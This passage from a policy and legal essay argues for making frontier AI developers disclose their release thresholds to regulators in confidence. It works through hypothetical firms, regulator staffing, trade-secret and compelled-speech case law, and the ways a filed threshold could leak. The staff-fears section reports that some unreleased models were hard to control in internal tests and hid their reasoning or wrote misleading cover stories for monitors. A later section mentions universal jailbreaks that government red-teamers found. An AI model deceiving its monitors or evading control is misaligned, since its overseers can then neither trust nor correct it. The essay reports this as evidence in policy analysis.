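Suppose Harrow has a rival, Lowell, which uses the same 200 biology questions and publishes the same vague sentence about safeguards. Harrow's cut-off is still 60 percent, or 55 after subtracting its 5-point margin. Lowell's cut-off is 75 percent, with no margin. In spring, both companies release models that score 50 percent, and neither adds special safeguards.

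At this point the objection is correct. The two models are equally capable on this test and have the same protections, so the different cut-offs don't affect anyone's safety.

In autumn, both companies finish models that score 65 percent. Harrow has to add filters and Lowell doesn't. An official who had read both thresholds in spring would have known months ahead that Lowell was prepared to release such a model without filters, while one who had only the test results would probably find out on the day of release. Results are the better guide to a model already on the market, but the criteria help predict what a developer will do with its next one.

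Outsiders could try to infer the thresholds from several releases. By the end of autumn, they could work out that Harrow's threshold is between 50 and 65 percent and that Lowell's is above 65. But models mostly get more capable, so a company's models tend to cross a given threshold only once. By the time outsiders can estimate the threshold, the company has already made the decision that depended on it. The estimate also assumes that neither company changed its test, moved its threshold or made an exception.

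Exceptions are even harder to infer. Suppose both companies' filters stop 98.7 percent of harmful requests, but Lowell requires 98 percent and Harrow requires 99. If both release their models, Lowell has met its standard and Harrow has made an exception to its own. The two releases look identical from outside, but an official ought to ask Lowell why its standard is so low and Harrow why it ignored its standard.

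The example proves that identical results can hide different thresholds, but not that any real company's threshold is well hidden. How well hidden thresholds are varies a lot. The Astra system card includes the biology cut-offs, so the premise is partly false for that part of OpenAI's threshold. But readers can't tell from the card how many cut-offs a model must clear, or how much further loss of monitoring OpenAI would accept.

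### Staff fears about unreleased models

Some recent evidence suggests that insiders know things about these decisions that outsiders don't. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, draws on more than two dozen sources. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. According to the sources, the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and some of the most advanced hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the monitors.

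People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only or to stop training new ones. Some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility starts in training, and that it may slow down or hold back even when that is costly. Anthropic also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work.

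This supports the premise in two ways. First, developers usually publish test results when they release a model, so the public had little chance of learning about these problems from a system card. Second, if employees who know about the tests still worry about what executives will decide, they presumably don't think the written criteria determine the decision. An outsider with only the published framework is less able to predict it than they are.

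But Mills's sources describe fears and control problems, not release criteria. The story gives no cut-off for either company and no evidence that either has lowered its threshold or released a model that failed to meet it. The models were still unreleased, as one would expect if the thresholds were working. Two dozen anonymous sources also can't establish how common these fears are at two large companies. And if the staff are arguing because nobody has decided what would count as safe enough, a duty to disclose would mainly reveal that the company has no settled threshold.

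### What a regulator could do with the threshold

An official who had both files could see that Harrow, after applying its margin, requires special safeguards at scores of 55 percent or higher, while Lowell requires them only at 75 percent or higher. Real comparisons would be harder because developers use different tests. Comparing a 60 percent cut-off on Harrow's questions with a 36.4 percent cut-off on one of OpenAI's tests would mean little. The official would have to compare the reasons for the cut-offs, such as the level of human expertise each represents, or ask both companies to run the same test.

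Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, worry that developers will excuse their own practices by pointing to rivals with weaker ones. A regulator that knew both companies' standards could also compare them to check such a claim, including when OpenAI used the clause that lets it adjust its requirements after a rival's release.

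A regulator who can see the file can also notice changes more easily. ARI, a US advocacy group, complains that under California's SB 53 a company can drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. The public can at least see that kind of change. But Harrow could raise its cut-off from 60 to 70 percent without changing its public sentence.

This argument assumes that the developer discloses the threshold it really uses. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an outsider without access to a company's models and systems may be unable to confirm what the company reports. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record can later be used against them. That is perhaps optimistic for a company under commercial pressure, but results provide a partial check. An official with both the threshold and the results could see whether Harrow kept releasing models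 that missed the threshold.

#### Staff and money

A regulator also needs people to read what it receives. The AI Office unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to The Next Web. The official figure from June is a little higher. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, reports that Commissioner Virkkunen told an MEP the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of them have technical backgrounds.

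Critics think this is far too few. Five members of the European Parliament warned the Commission in May that the Office's resources did not match its tasks. One of them, Axel Voss, had previously argued that its compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200 people, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030.

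The United States is in a much weaker position than Britain. Its testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), belongs to the Commerce Department and receives $10 million a year. According to ABC News, that is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The center hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and in November the center still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

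Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently become involved in supervising the center's staff. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. Critics fear that political pressure could alter or mute the center's findings, while others expect the move to give the center more influence and perhaps more money.

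The shortage of staff is a weaker objection in Brussels than it first appears. If the Code's safety duties apply to only 5 to 15 companies, as its drafters assumed, a team of 36 has roughly two to seven people for each company. That is probably too few to check all the evidence behind every release, but it is enough to read several pages of criteria and ask about any that seem odd. A small office may even need the criteria more than a large one, because they help it decide where to look. Bommasani and colleagues argue more generally that transparency about a developer's conduct helps a government target its limited enforcement resources.

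The objection is stronger in Washington, and money would not fully answer it, because even an official who understands a threshold perfectly is of little use if a superior can suppress the official's conclusion.

#### Early standards that stick

Officials might also treat the first thresholds they receive as the correct ones. A company that had disclosed a cut-off of 60 percent would then hesitate to change it, even if the test had become useless. This is a realistic danger, since OpenAI already suspects that two of the biology tests Astra passed have become too easy to be informative. ARI similarly fears that federal legislation could lock in a standard that cannot keep up with the technology.

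The law can require developers to disclose their thresholds and still let them change those thresholds freely, provided they report each change and the reason for it. Officials could still make a company feel that relaxing a threshold looks suspicious, and no statute can entirely prevent that. On balance, though, a company that can explain why a test is obsolete should be able to replace it.

Standards can also become fixed without a regulator's involvement. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of the early internet, which its designers built for a small, trusted community. Researchers had identified security weaknesses well before 1988, when a graduate student's program infected 5 to 10 percent of connected machines within a day. Policymakers responded to individual incidents, and the underlying weaknesses remained as the network became commercial. If the first AI developers' release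 habits become industry conventions, regulators who never saw them will have had no chance to object.

#### Shared blame

A regulator that sees a threshold and does not object may share the blame if something goes wrong. Suppose Harrow sends an official the 98.7 percent result, the safety committee's objection and the chief executive's reasons. The official has four other files to read and does not reply. Six months later, someone uses the model to cause serious harm. Harrow's lawyers can argue that the government knew everything and raised no concern.

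This could weaken the company's sense of responsibility and reassure the public without good reason. A nervous official might also object to every threshold out of caution, or avoid asking questions whose answers would create a duty to act. Knowing about a problem doesn't guarantee that a regulator will act on it, as the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank showed before it failed in 2023.

The law can reduce the problem by stating that receiving a threshold is not approval of it, and that a developer can't use the regulator's silence as a defence. It could also require the official to record, by a fixed date, whether they have read the file and what they have asked. A legislature could then find out whether the regulator missed a warning or lacked the power to respond to it.

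These measures would deal with the legal problem better than the political one. After a disaster, voters are unlikely to care much whether the regulator approved a document or only received it. But a regulator that chose not to look would probably be criticized too, as Benifei's complaint about the corporate blog suggests. The objection is a better reason to give the regulator enough staff to reply and some power to act than to keep the information from it.

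### Whether a milder measure would do

#### The regulator's own tests

Perhaps officials should test the models themselves instead. Testing can find problems that no document would reveal, including ones the developer missed. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, of the evaluation nonprofit METR, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers also examined non-public versions of safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI. Their findings included "universal jailbreaks", techniques that get past a model's protections across many kinds of request. The companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

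A developer's own threshold matters much more because no regulator is close to being able to test every model thoroughly before release and block the dangerous ones. The Next Web reported in July that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Office has since gained the legal power to demand access, but it still needs the staff and time to use it.

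Testing isn't clearly less intrusive, either. The developer has to open its models, and sometimes its internal systems, to outsiders, which is a much bigger imposition than sending them a few pages of criteria. An official who tested Lowell's model would learn that it scored 65 percent, but not that Lowell was willing to accept a score as high as 75.

#### Liability

Under a pure liability system, developers would choose their own thresholds and pay for the harm they caused. This would give companies a reason to be careful without requiring officials to understand the technology, and a court could still order a company to produce its internal criteria after an accident.

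Liability can come decades after the harm begins. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, but US tobacco companies did not reach their main settlement with the states until 1998. The payments were estimated at between $200 billion and $240 billion over the first 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues note that litigation eventually revealed what the companies knew, but only after a decades-long public health crisis. Liability is even less suited to a catastrophe so large that the developer could not pay for it. Disclosure can also support liability, because a dated record of the threshold would help a court decide whether the developer had been careless.

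#### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Many developers must already report serious incidents. California allows 15 days for most reports and New York's amended law allows 72 hours. Both require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Bommasani and colleagues support this kind of reporting because it shows regulators which risks occur in practice.

Kwon and Casper object that incident reports "capture failures but not the ongoing operations that precede them". A report on Harrow's model would describe the harm but might not mention that the filters had missed their pass mark before release. Incident reports can still be very useful if smaller accidents come before larger ones and have the same causes, but if the first serious incident is a catastrophe, they come too late to prevent it.

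Whistleblowers can speak up before an accident, and Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a channel for them. But somebody has to recognise the problem and risk their career to report it, so whistleblowing is a poor way for a regulator to learn about ordinary release decisions. Mills's sources described their fears, but officials reading the story still wouldn't have known either company's threshold.

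None of these measures reliably shows a regulator, before a release, how much risk a developer is prepared to accept. Auditors or officials stationed inside the company might be able to tell the regulator, but they would have to see the threshold themselves. A right to ask for the threshold is milder than a duty to send it automatically, and would achieve most of what the duty would if officials used it routinely. The AI Office is not yet known to do so.

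### Which premises depend on facts

The premise about risk to outsiders needs little evidence, because it requires only that a release can seriously harm people who had no say in it. The size of the risk affects only how much disclosure is worth its drawbacks.

The premise that regulators can't infer a developer's threshold from its results is partly a matter of logic, since two developers with identical results can have different cut-offs. How much remains hidden varies by company and could change with the next system card. If a developer published its cut-offs, margins and overrides in advance, a regulator would have much less to demand.

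The case against milder measures depends partly on questions that are still open. Lawsuits and incident reports come after harm by definition, but nobody yet knows whether small AI accidents will give enough warning of large ones, or whether government tests will become good enough to make developers' own criteria unnecessary.

The premise about what a regulator could do depends almost entirely on facts that differ from place to place. The AI Office has the legal powers and a small technical staff. CAISI has neither a permanent head nor secure independence, so a federal law requiring developers to disclose their thresholds to it might achieve very little today.

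## Whether a release threshold is a trade secret

A developer that doesn't want to show officials its release threshold can object that the threshold is its property. Parts of a threshold probably meet the legal definition of a trade secret, although the cut-off score, which an official would want first, probably doesn't. But governments in the United States and Europe routinely demand trade secrets from companies, and the serious legal limits mostly concern what a government does with them afterwards.

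### The legal definitions

The main American definition of a trade secret is in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a federal law that lets companies sue over stolen secrets. It covers almost any business, scientific or technical information, including methods and compilations, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have "independent economic value", actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

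The EU's equivalent, Directive 2016/943, protects information that is secret and has commercial value because it is secret, if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Information counts as secret if specialists in the field don't generally know it and can't easily get it. A precise combination of parts can be secret even if specialists know every part. The two definitions should nearly always give the same answer for a release threshold.

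Developers can usually show that they keep their internal files secret, because they restrict access and make employees sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic shares its full Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, but that wouldn't defeat a trade secret claim as long as those employees have to keep the contents confidential.

Economic value is harder to show. Hattingh (2026) points out in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that companies have a stronger claim to precise working details, such as a recipe, than to general facts, because a competitor can copy a recipe.

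### What a rival would gain from Harrow's file

Suppose somebody at Harrow leaks the whole file on the Tuesday release to Lowell, its rival.

Lowell learns that Harrow's cut-off is 60 percent, less a margin of 5 points. It can't use that number to build a better model, and it can't apply the number to its own models without the 200 questions. Lowell can tell from the number how cautious Harrow is, and might use it to guess when extra safeguards will delay Harrow's next release. Potential value counts, so a court might accept this argument for a cut-off that Harrow has yet to apply, but the claim would be weak. OpenAI published its four biology cut-offs for Astra, which suggests that it didn't expect rivals to profit much from them.

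The 200 questions have a much stronger claim to be a trade secret. Harrow paid expert biologists to write them, and Lowell could save that money by using them. Lowell could also train its next model to get these questions wrong, so that the model looked safer than it was. Harrow's claim would fail if it had used a public test. If it had licensed a private test from an outside evaluator, the secret would belong to the evaluator.

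Harrow's method for drawing out the model's full ability is probably the most valuable item. Suppose the model scores 48 percent when testers just ask it the questions, and 57 percent when it drafts several answers, criticises them and searches a library of laboratory manuals. Lowell could use the same technique to sell a better research assistant. Methods that reveal what a model can do often also help it do more, so the developer's safety file contains some of its product development. Harrow could still disclose that it tested the model with extra tools, because that would reveal little about the method.

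The safeguard configuration also qualifies as a trade secret if it is detailed enough. It covers which model screens requests, what examples Harrow trained it on, and how suspicious a request must look before the filters block it. A filter that stops as many harmful requests while turning away fewer paying biologists is worth money to any developer. The 99 percent pass mark and the 98.7 percent result don't qualify on the same grounds, because Lowell couldn't build a filter from either.

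Attackers would probably do more harm with Harrow's filter settings than Lowell would, but trade secret law is poorly suited to stopping them because it protects economic value. California's SB 53 sensibly lists cybersecurity and public safety as grounds for redaction separate from trade secrets. Harrow could therefore have a strong reason to keep the settings from the public even if they had no commercial value.

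Only parts of the decision memo are likely to qualify as trade secrets. A planned launch date or a revenue forecast would qualify before the release, though the date would lose its value on Tuesday. An account of filter designs that failed could qualify for longer, because it would save Lowell from trying them. The safety committee's objection and the chief executive's reasons for overruling it are much harder to protect. Disclosing them could embarrass Harrow, but avoiding embarrassment isn't the kind of value that either definition requires.

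Harrow's lawyers would do better to claim the whole file. Both definitions can cover a combination of parts, and a rival with the entire file would get a working safety process that took Harrow years to develop. A court could well accept that claim even if it thought the cut-off alone was worthless.

### Whether a government may demand it anyway

EU law is fairly clear that a developer can't refuse a regulator's request for information merely because the answer is a trade secret. Directive 2016/943 leaves in force the EU and national rules that require companies to disclose information, including trade secrets, to public authorities in the public interest, and Article 91 of the AI Act is such a rule.

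The Defend Trade Secrets Act doesn't block such demands either. It doesn't prohibit lawful government activity, and it gives immunity to people who reveal a secret to an official in confidence to report a suspected violation of law. The possible obstacle is the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation.

#### Monsanto's pesticide data

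In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause. Monsanto had to submit research data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it could sell its pesticides. Congress had allowed the EPA to use one company's data when assessing a competitor's product, and to publish data on health and safety. Monsanto argued that these provisions took its property.

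The outcome depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so the Court held that breaking the guarantee could be a taking. After 1978, companies knew in advance how the EPA could use and publish their data, so the Court found no taking when a company accepted those terms in return for permission to sell its product. It also found no taking for data submitted before 1972, when the law did not guarantee confidentiality.

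Even a company that had suffered a taking was entitled only to money. Musser (2026) notes in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that the Court approved a system that required companies to arbitrate the value of their data before going to a judge.

A law that made Harrow submit its threshold before each release would resemble the arrangement for pesticide makers after 1978, because Harrow would know the terms in advance. Developers could reasonably reply that pesticide makers needed a licence, whereas an American developer needs no licence to release a model and so would get nothing in exchange for its secrets. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides and refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special government benefit that could justify taking part of the crop. A court would have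 to decide whether a frontier model is more like raisins or a dangerous pesticide, and a developer that already treats its model as a possible aid to biological weapons would have some trouble arguing against the pesticide comparison.

#### Tobacco ingredients

*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) is the best precedent for companies. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish them if this could reduce risks to health. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the law down. Musser describes the case as the only one in which a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation.

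The two judges in the majority disagreed about why. One thought that publication would destroy the secret's entire value, and that a regulation with that effect is a taking "per se", without any weighing of interests. The other applied the usual test from *Penn Central* (1978), under which courts weigh the owner's economic loss, its reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. Musser concludes that this area of law is unpredictable, which seems right given how few decisions there are.

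The threat to trade secrets in *Reilly* came from publication. Since the 1980s, federal law had required cigarette makers to give health officials combined ingredient lists, which the officials had to keep confidential. Those lists revealed less than Massachusetts wanted because they did not name brands, but even a full recipe keeps its commercial value if regulators hold it where competitors cannot read it.

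#### Submission in confidence

The same reasoning applies to Harrow. If an official reads the threshold and keeps it secret, Harrow can keep using everything in the file and Lowell still can't. Harrow's economic loss is close to zero unless the file leaks or is released through a public-records request. A loss that small makes a taking very hard to prove under the *Penn Central* test.

A developer could argue that the government takes its property merely by reading its release criteria. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, based its per se takings claim on the right to exclude others from possessing confidential information. An official who has a copy also possesses that information. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by giving union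 organisers access to farms, but it also wrote that health and safety inspections will generally not be takings. A regulator reading a safety file is much closer to an inspector than to a union organiser.

Musser suggests that legislators who may want to publish information later should avoid promising to keep it confidential, since the broken promise helped Monsanto. But a confidential system has to make that promise, or developers will assume that anything they submit is likely to be published. The promise makes thresholds easier to collect but harder to publish later, which is a reasonable trade-off if the aim is to let a regulator see them.

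### xAI v. Bonta

The leading American test of these arguments in AI concerns training data. California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, and how the developer cleaned them. The law applies to models released since 2022 and has no exception for trade secrets.

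xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025. It published a limited summary the next day and asked the court to stop the state from demanding more while the case proceeded. It had three claims. It argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, that it forced the company to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and that it was too vague to follow.

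On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that xAI had standing to sue, because it had only partly complied and the state would not rule out enforcement. But he found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win any of its claims.

The takings claim failed at this stage because xAI had not identified its trade secrets. Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but xAI described the AI industry in general terms and did not allege that its own datasets were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals".

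xAI came closer on speech. Bernal thought that the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help people choose between AI products, and the Constitution protects commercial speech less strongly than political speech. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a state must show that its law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, partly because the record said little about whether California could have asked for less. A possibility wasn't enough for an injunction.

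He gave the vagueness claim less credit. xAI objected that the law didn't define "dataset", but it had used the word throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, summarises the briefs. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals which data to collect. California replies that the law asks for general descriptions and that xAI still hasn't named a specific secret it would have to publish. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, sided with the state, and Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its case for a relaxed standard of review for accurate information about products.

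The judges heard the appeal on November 18, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by November 28. Bernal has paused the rest of the case, but developers still have to publish their summaries.

Sokhansanj (2026) observes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their own summaries, apparently without difficulty. This weakens xAI's claim, but it is stronger evidence of how little detail the summaries contain than of how much a state could demand. A release threshold with its test questions attached would be far more specific, and a developer could probably identify secrets in it to Bernal's satisfaction. But xAI's best argument about lost secrecy depends on AB 2013 requiring publication, so a developer could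 not use it against a rule that required only confidential disclosure to regulators.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, and American courts apply it to companies. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a dispute over drug prices, argues that a company's right to stay silent is almost as important as its right to speak, and perhaps more important. An objection based on this right could matter more than the takings claim when disclosure is confidential, because a company can object to being made to speak even if the regulator keeps the information secret.

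*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) shows how the objection can succeed. California required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit sided with X Corp., reasoning that the reports made companies take positions on how to moderate controversial content. It applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to have a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it.

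Keeping a report confidential doesn't automatically avoid this problem. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, also from 2024, the same court considered confidential reports in which online businesses had to assess the risks of their services to children. The court rejected California's argument that the First Amendment didn't apply to such reports. It again applied strict scrutiny, because the law made businesses give opinions on a contested public issue.

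Courts have, however, upheld other requirements to report to regulators. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld investment managers' duty to report their holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The court applied a very lenient test and limited its ruling to disclosures made only to the Commission.

Judge Lucy Koh tried to reconcile these cases in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). She wrote for a divided Ninth Circuit panel that upheld an Oregon law requiring drug companies to report the factors behind large price increases. In her view, courts should reserve strict scrutiny for reporting requirements that force companies to express political or ideological opinions, and shouldn't presume that it applies to the thousands of ordinary reports that businesses file. But she didn't adopt this as a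 rule, because she concluded that the Oregon reports were commercial speech and that the law was constitutional with or without such a rule.

Under Koh's approach, it looks safe to require Harrow to disclose most of its threshold. The 60 percent cut-off and the committee's vote are facts about what the company did. Koh reasoned that a company can report what it considered when it set a price "as a matter of historical fact", without giving an opinion. The same applies to the reasons in an existing decision memo.

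A duty to write new reasons, which a workable disclosure law needs, is more open to a compelled-speech challenge. An official who orders a company to explain why a catastrophic risk is acceptable is asking for something close to an opinion. The legal risk also depends on the subject. The EU's Code of Practice makes companies set tiers for the manipulation of large populations. An American law that made them define harmful manipulation would look uncomfortably like the one in *X Corp.*, though a law that made them state a cut-off on a virology test would not.

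Oregon's defence of its law also shows that a disclosure duty that is safe from a trade-secret challenge may give regulators little information. The state told the judges that it would accept an answer as brief as "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return". A developer allowed to describe a release decision that briefly might write "test results, safeguards and market conditions", which would not tell the official what threshold the developer had used.

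Confidentiality could both hurt and help the government's defense of a reporting duty. Koh classed the drug reports as commercial speech partly because they inform buyers, which a confidential report doesn't do. If courts presume strict scrutiny for every report that isn't commercial speech, as the drug companies wanted, a duty to report confidentially could face a harder test than a duty to publish. That would be perverse, which is a good reason to prefer Koh's approach. Once a court has chosen its test, however, confidentiality should help the government. A state has a compelling interest in preventing mass casualties, and a report to a few officials is more narrowly tailored than a public one.

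The law could soon change. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that in November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. A report on financial risk is more like a memo explaining a release decision than like a release threshold, so the block is a mildly bad sign for a rule requiring developers to give their reasons.

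The drug companies have asked the Supreme Court to review Koh's decision, in a case now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. On June 22, 2026, the Court asked for the federal government's views. It does this in about a dozen cases a term, according to *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (Morgan, 2026). The petition covers both the scrutiny that applies to government reporting requirements and whether companies in heavily regulated industries can expect to keep their trade secrets, according to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day* (2026). A broad ruling for the companies could endanger an AI disclosure law even if the regulator kept everything it received secret.

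### The developers' best case

AI developers depend on secrecy more than most companies do. Musser explains that trade secrecy is often the only legal protection for their innovations. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, come from a mathematical process, so they lack the human author that copyright requires, and patents don't cover abstract ideas. A drug company whose secrets leak may still have a patent, but much of an AI developer's advantage lies in know-how that it can't patent and can't recover once rivals have it.

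Developers can also argue that they built this know-how before anyone told them to expect disclosure. In the Oregon case, all three judges rejected the takings claim, and Koh's majority relied in part on how heavily governments already regulate drugs. xAI objects that pesticides were heavily regulated too, and Monsanto still had a valid claim. That is fair, though Monsanto's claim survived only for the years in which the law had promised secrecy. AI was lightly regulated when xAI began in 2023, so its expectation of secrecy was arguably more reasonable than a drug company's. The argument is weaker for release thresholds than for old training data, because developers revise their tests and cut-offs every few months and would soon be writing all of them knowing about the disclosure law.

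A developer doesn't need to show that its whole threshold is a trade secret. If the questions and the elicitation method qualify, the company has a sound claim to keep that part of the file secret, and the rest may be hard to understand without it. For example, a cut-off of 60 percent means little to an official who can't see the test. Harrow could reasonably say that any useful disclosure would include some of its most valuable secrets.

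That is a strong argument against publishing the file. If the regulator must keep the file secret, the argument mainly supports handling it carefully, and perhaps letting officials inspect the questions at Harrow's offices without taking a copy. The law could also require Harrow to mark each item it considers secret and explain what a rival would gain from it.

Without such a requirement, companies tend to claim many trade secrets. By May 2020, drug manufacturers had made 4,865 trade secret claims in 1,112 reports to Oregon, more than four per report, and the industry put the number for December 2023 at over 10,500. Koh notes that the state has never published any of the information claimed as a trade secret. Some of the claims were surely valid, but companies had little reason to limit them.

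## How a disclosed threshold could reach competitors or attackers

A confidential filing can get out even if the regulator never publishes it. A court can order a company to produce it, one agency can send it to another, an official who has read it can leave for a rival, and a hacker can copy an official's whole mailbox. The law has reasonable barriers against most of these but can do least about theft. Hackers have taken sensitive company information from at least two major regulators since 2020.

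### Public-records requests

Anyone can request a US federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and "confidential" commercial or financial information. If a company had been required to submit the information, courts used to ask whether releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm. Harrow would have struggled to show such harm from releasing its 60 percent cut-off, since Lowell couldn't build anything with the number.

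The Supreme Court abandoned this test in 2019, in a dispute over data on how much individual grocery stores took in food stamps. According to the Department of Justice's summary, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), six justices held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has assured its privacy. They left open whether the assurance is necessary. Justice Breyer and two colleagues would also have required "genuine harm" to the owner's economic or business interests, and Breyer thought embarrassment was not enough.

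The ruling mostly helps with the parts of a threshold that aren't trade secrets. Harrow's cut-off could stay private. So could the memo in which the chief executive overrules her committee, though it might well have been released under Breyer's test. A disclosure law should therefore promise confidentiality explicitly. Even then, a requester could argue that a cut-off on a biology test isn't "commercial" information. And since 2016, agencies have had to foresee harm to an interest the exemption protects before they withhold a record, which may bring back part of the test the Court dropped.

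States have their own records laws. California's AI law, in the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, exempts incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use, and whistleblowers' reports from them. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments, and the exemption still applies when the state's AI office sends a report to another government body. The exemption for internal-use assessments cites section 1421, apparently by mistake, since the duty to submit them is in section 1422. A court would probably apply the exemption anyway, because the law also requires the office to let developers submit the assessment summaries confidentially.

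Neither state's list mentions release thresholds, because neither state collects them. A legislature that required developers to submit thresholds would need to add an exemption at the same time.

Regulation 1049/2001 gives the public a right to request the European Commission's documents. The Commission can refuse if disclosing them would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A campaigner could argue that there is such an interest in the release criteria for a dangerous model, and the argument would be most persuasive just after an accident.

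### Lawsuits and enforcement files

Suppose somebody uses Harrow's model to attack a hospital, and the hospital sues Harrow. The hospital's lawyers can ask for the threshold in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. A public-records exemption doesn't by itself prevent this. But the hospital could get the documents from Harrow even if no regulator had a copy, so submitting them to a regulator adds little risk. A duty to write down reasons adds more risk, because it creates documents that Harrow might otherwise never have written.

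Federal judges can restrict who sees trade secrets and other confidential commercial information. If Lowell were the plaintiff, the judge could let only Lowell's outside lawyers and experts see Harrow's file. This protection weakens at trial, because American courts presume that evidence is public and a judge needs a good reason to seal it.

The European Commission has a similar arrangement for its own cases. Before it fines a developer under the AI Act, it must let the developer respond to the evidence, some of which may come from a rival. For example, the Commission might use Harrow's 60 percent cut-off to argue that Lowell's 75 percent was careless. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, Lowell would then get the documents mentioned in the Commission's preliminary findings, minus any business secrets. A limited number of named outside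 lawyers, economists and technical experts could normally read the entire unredacted file, but they couldn't show it to Lowell or use it for unrelated purposes. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from them.

These advisers can't be Lowell's employees when they get access. If an adviser joins Lowell or another company in the same market during the investigation or in the three years after it, they must promptly tell the Commission and assure it that they no longer have the documents. The rule doesn't prevent them from taking the job, and they will still remember that Harrow's cut-off was 60 percent even after returning the file.

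Harrow would also have to protect its own business secrets. The Commission can ask it to identify them and justify each claim, and can treat the material as non-confidential if Harrow doesn't comply. If the Commission rejects a claim, Harrow has one week to object. The Commission can then order disclosure, but not sooner than a week after it notifies Harrow, so Harrow could have as little as two weeks to persuade a court to intervene.

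### Officials, experts and other agencies

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Authorities can request only data that is strictly necessary, must secure it against cyberattacks, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion is a good protection because it prevents later theft. But the Commission would need old files to notice changes in thresholds over time, so it would have to argue that this comparison justifies keeping them.

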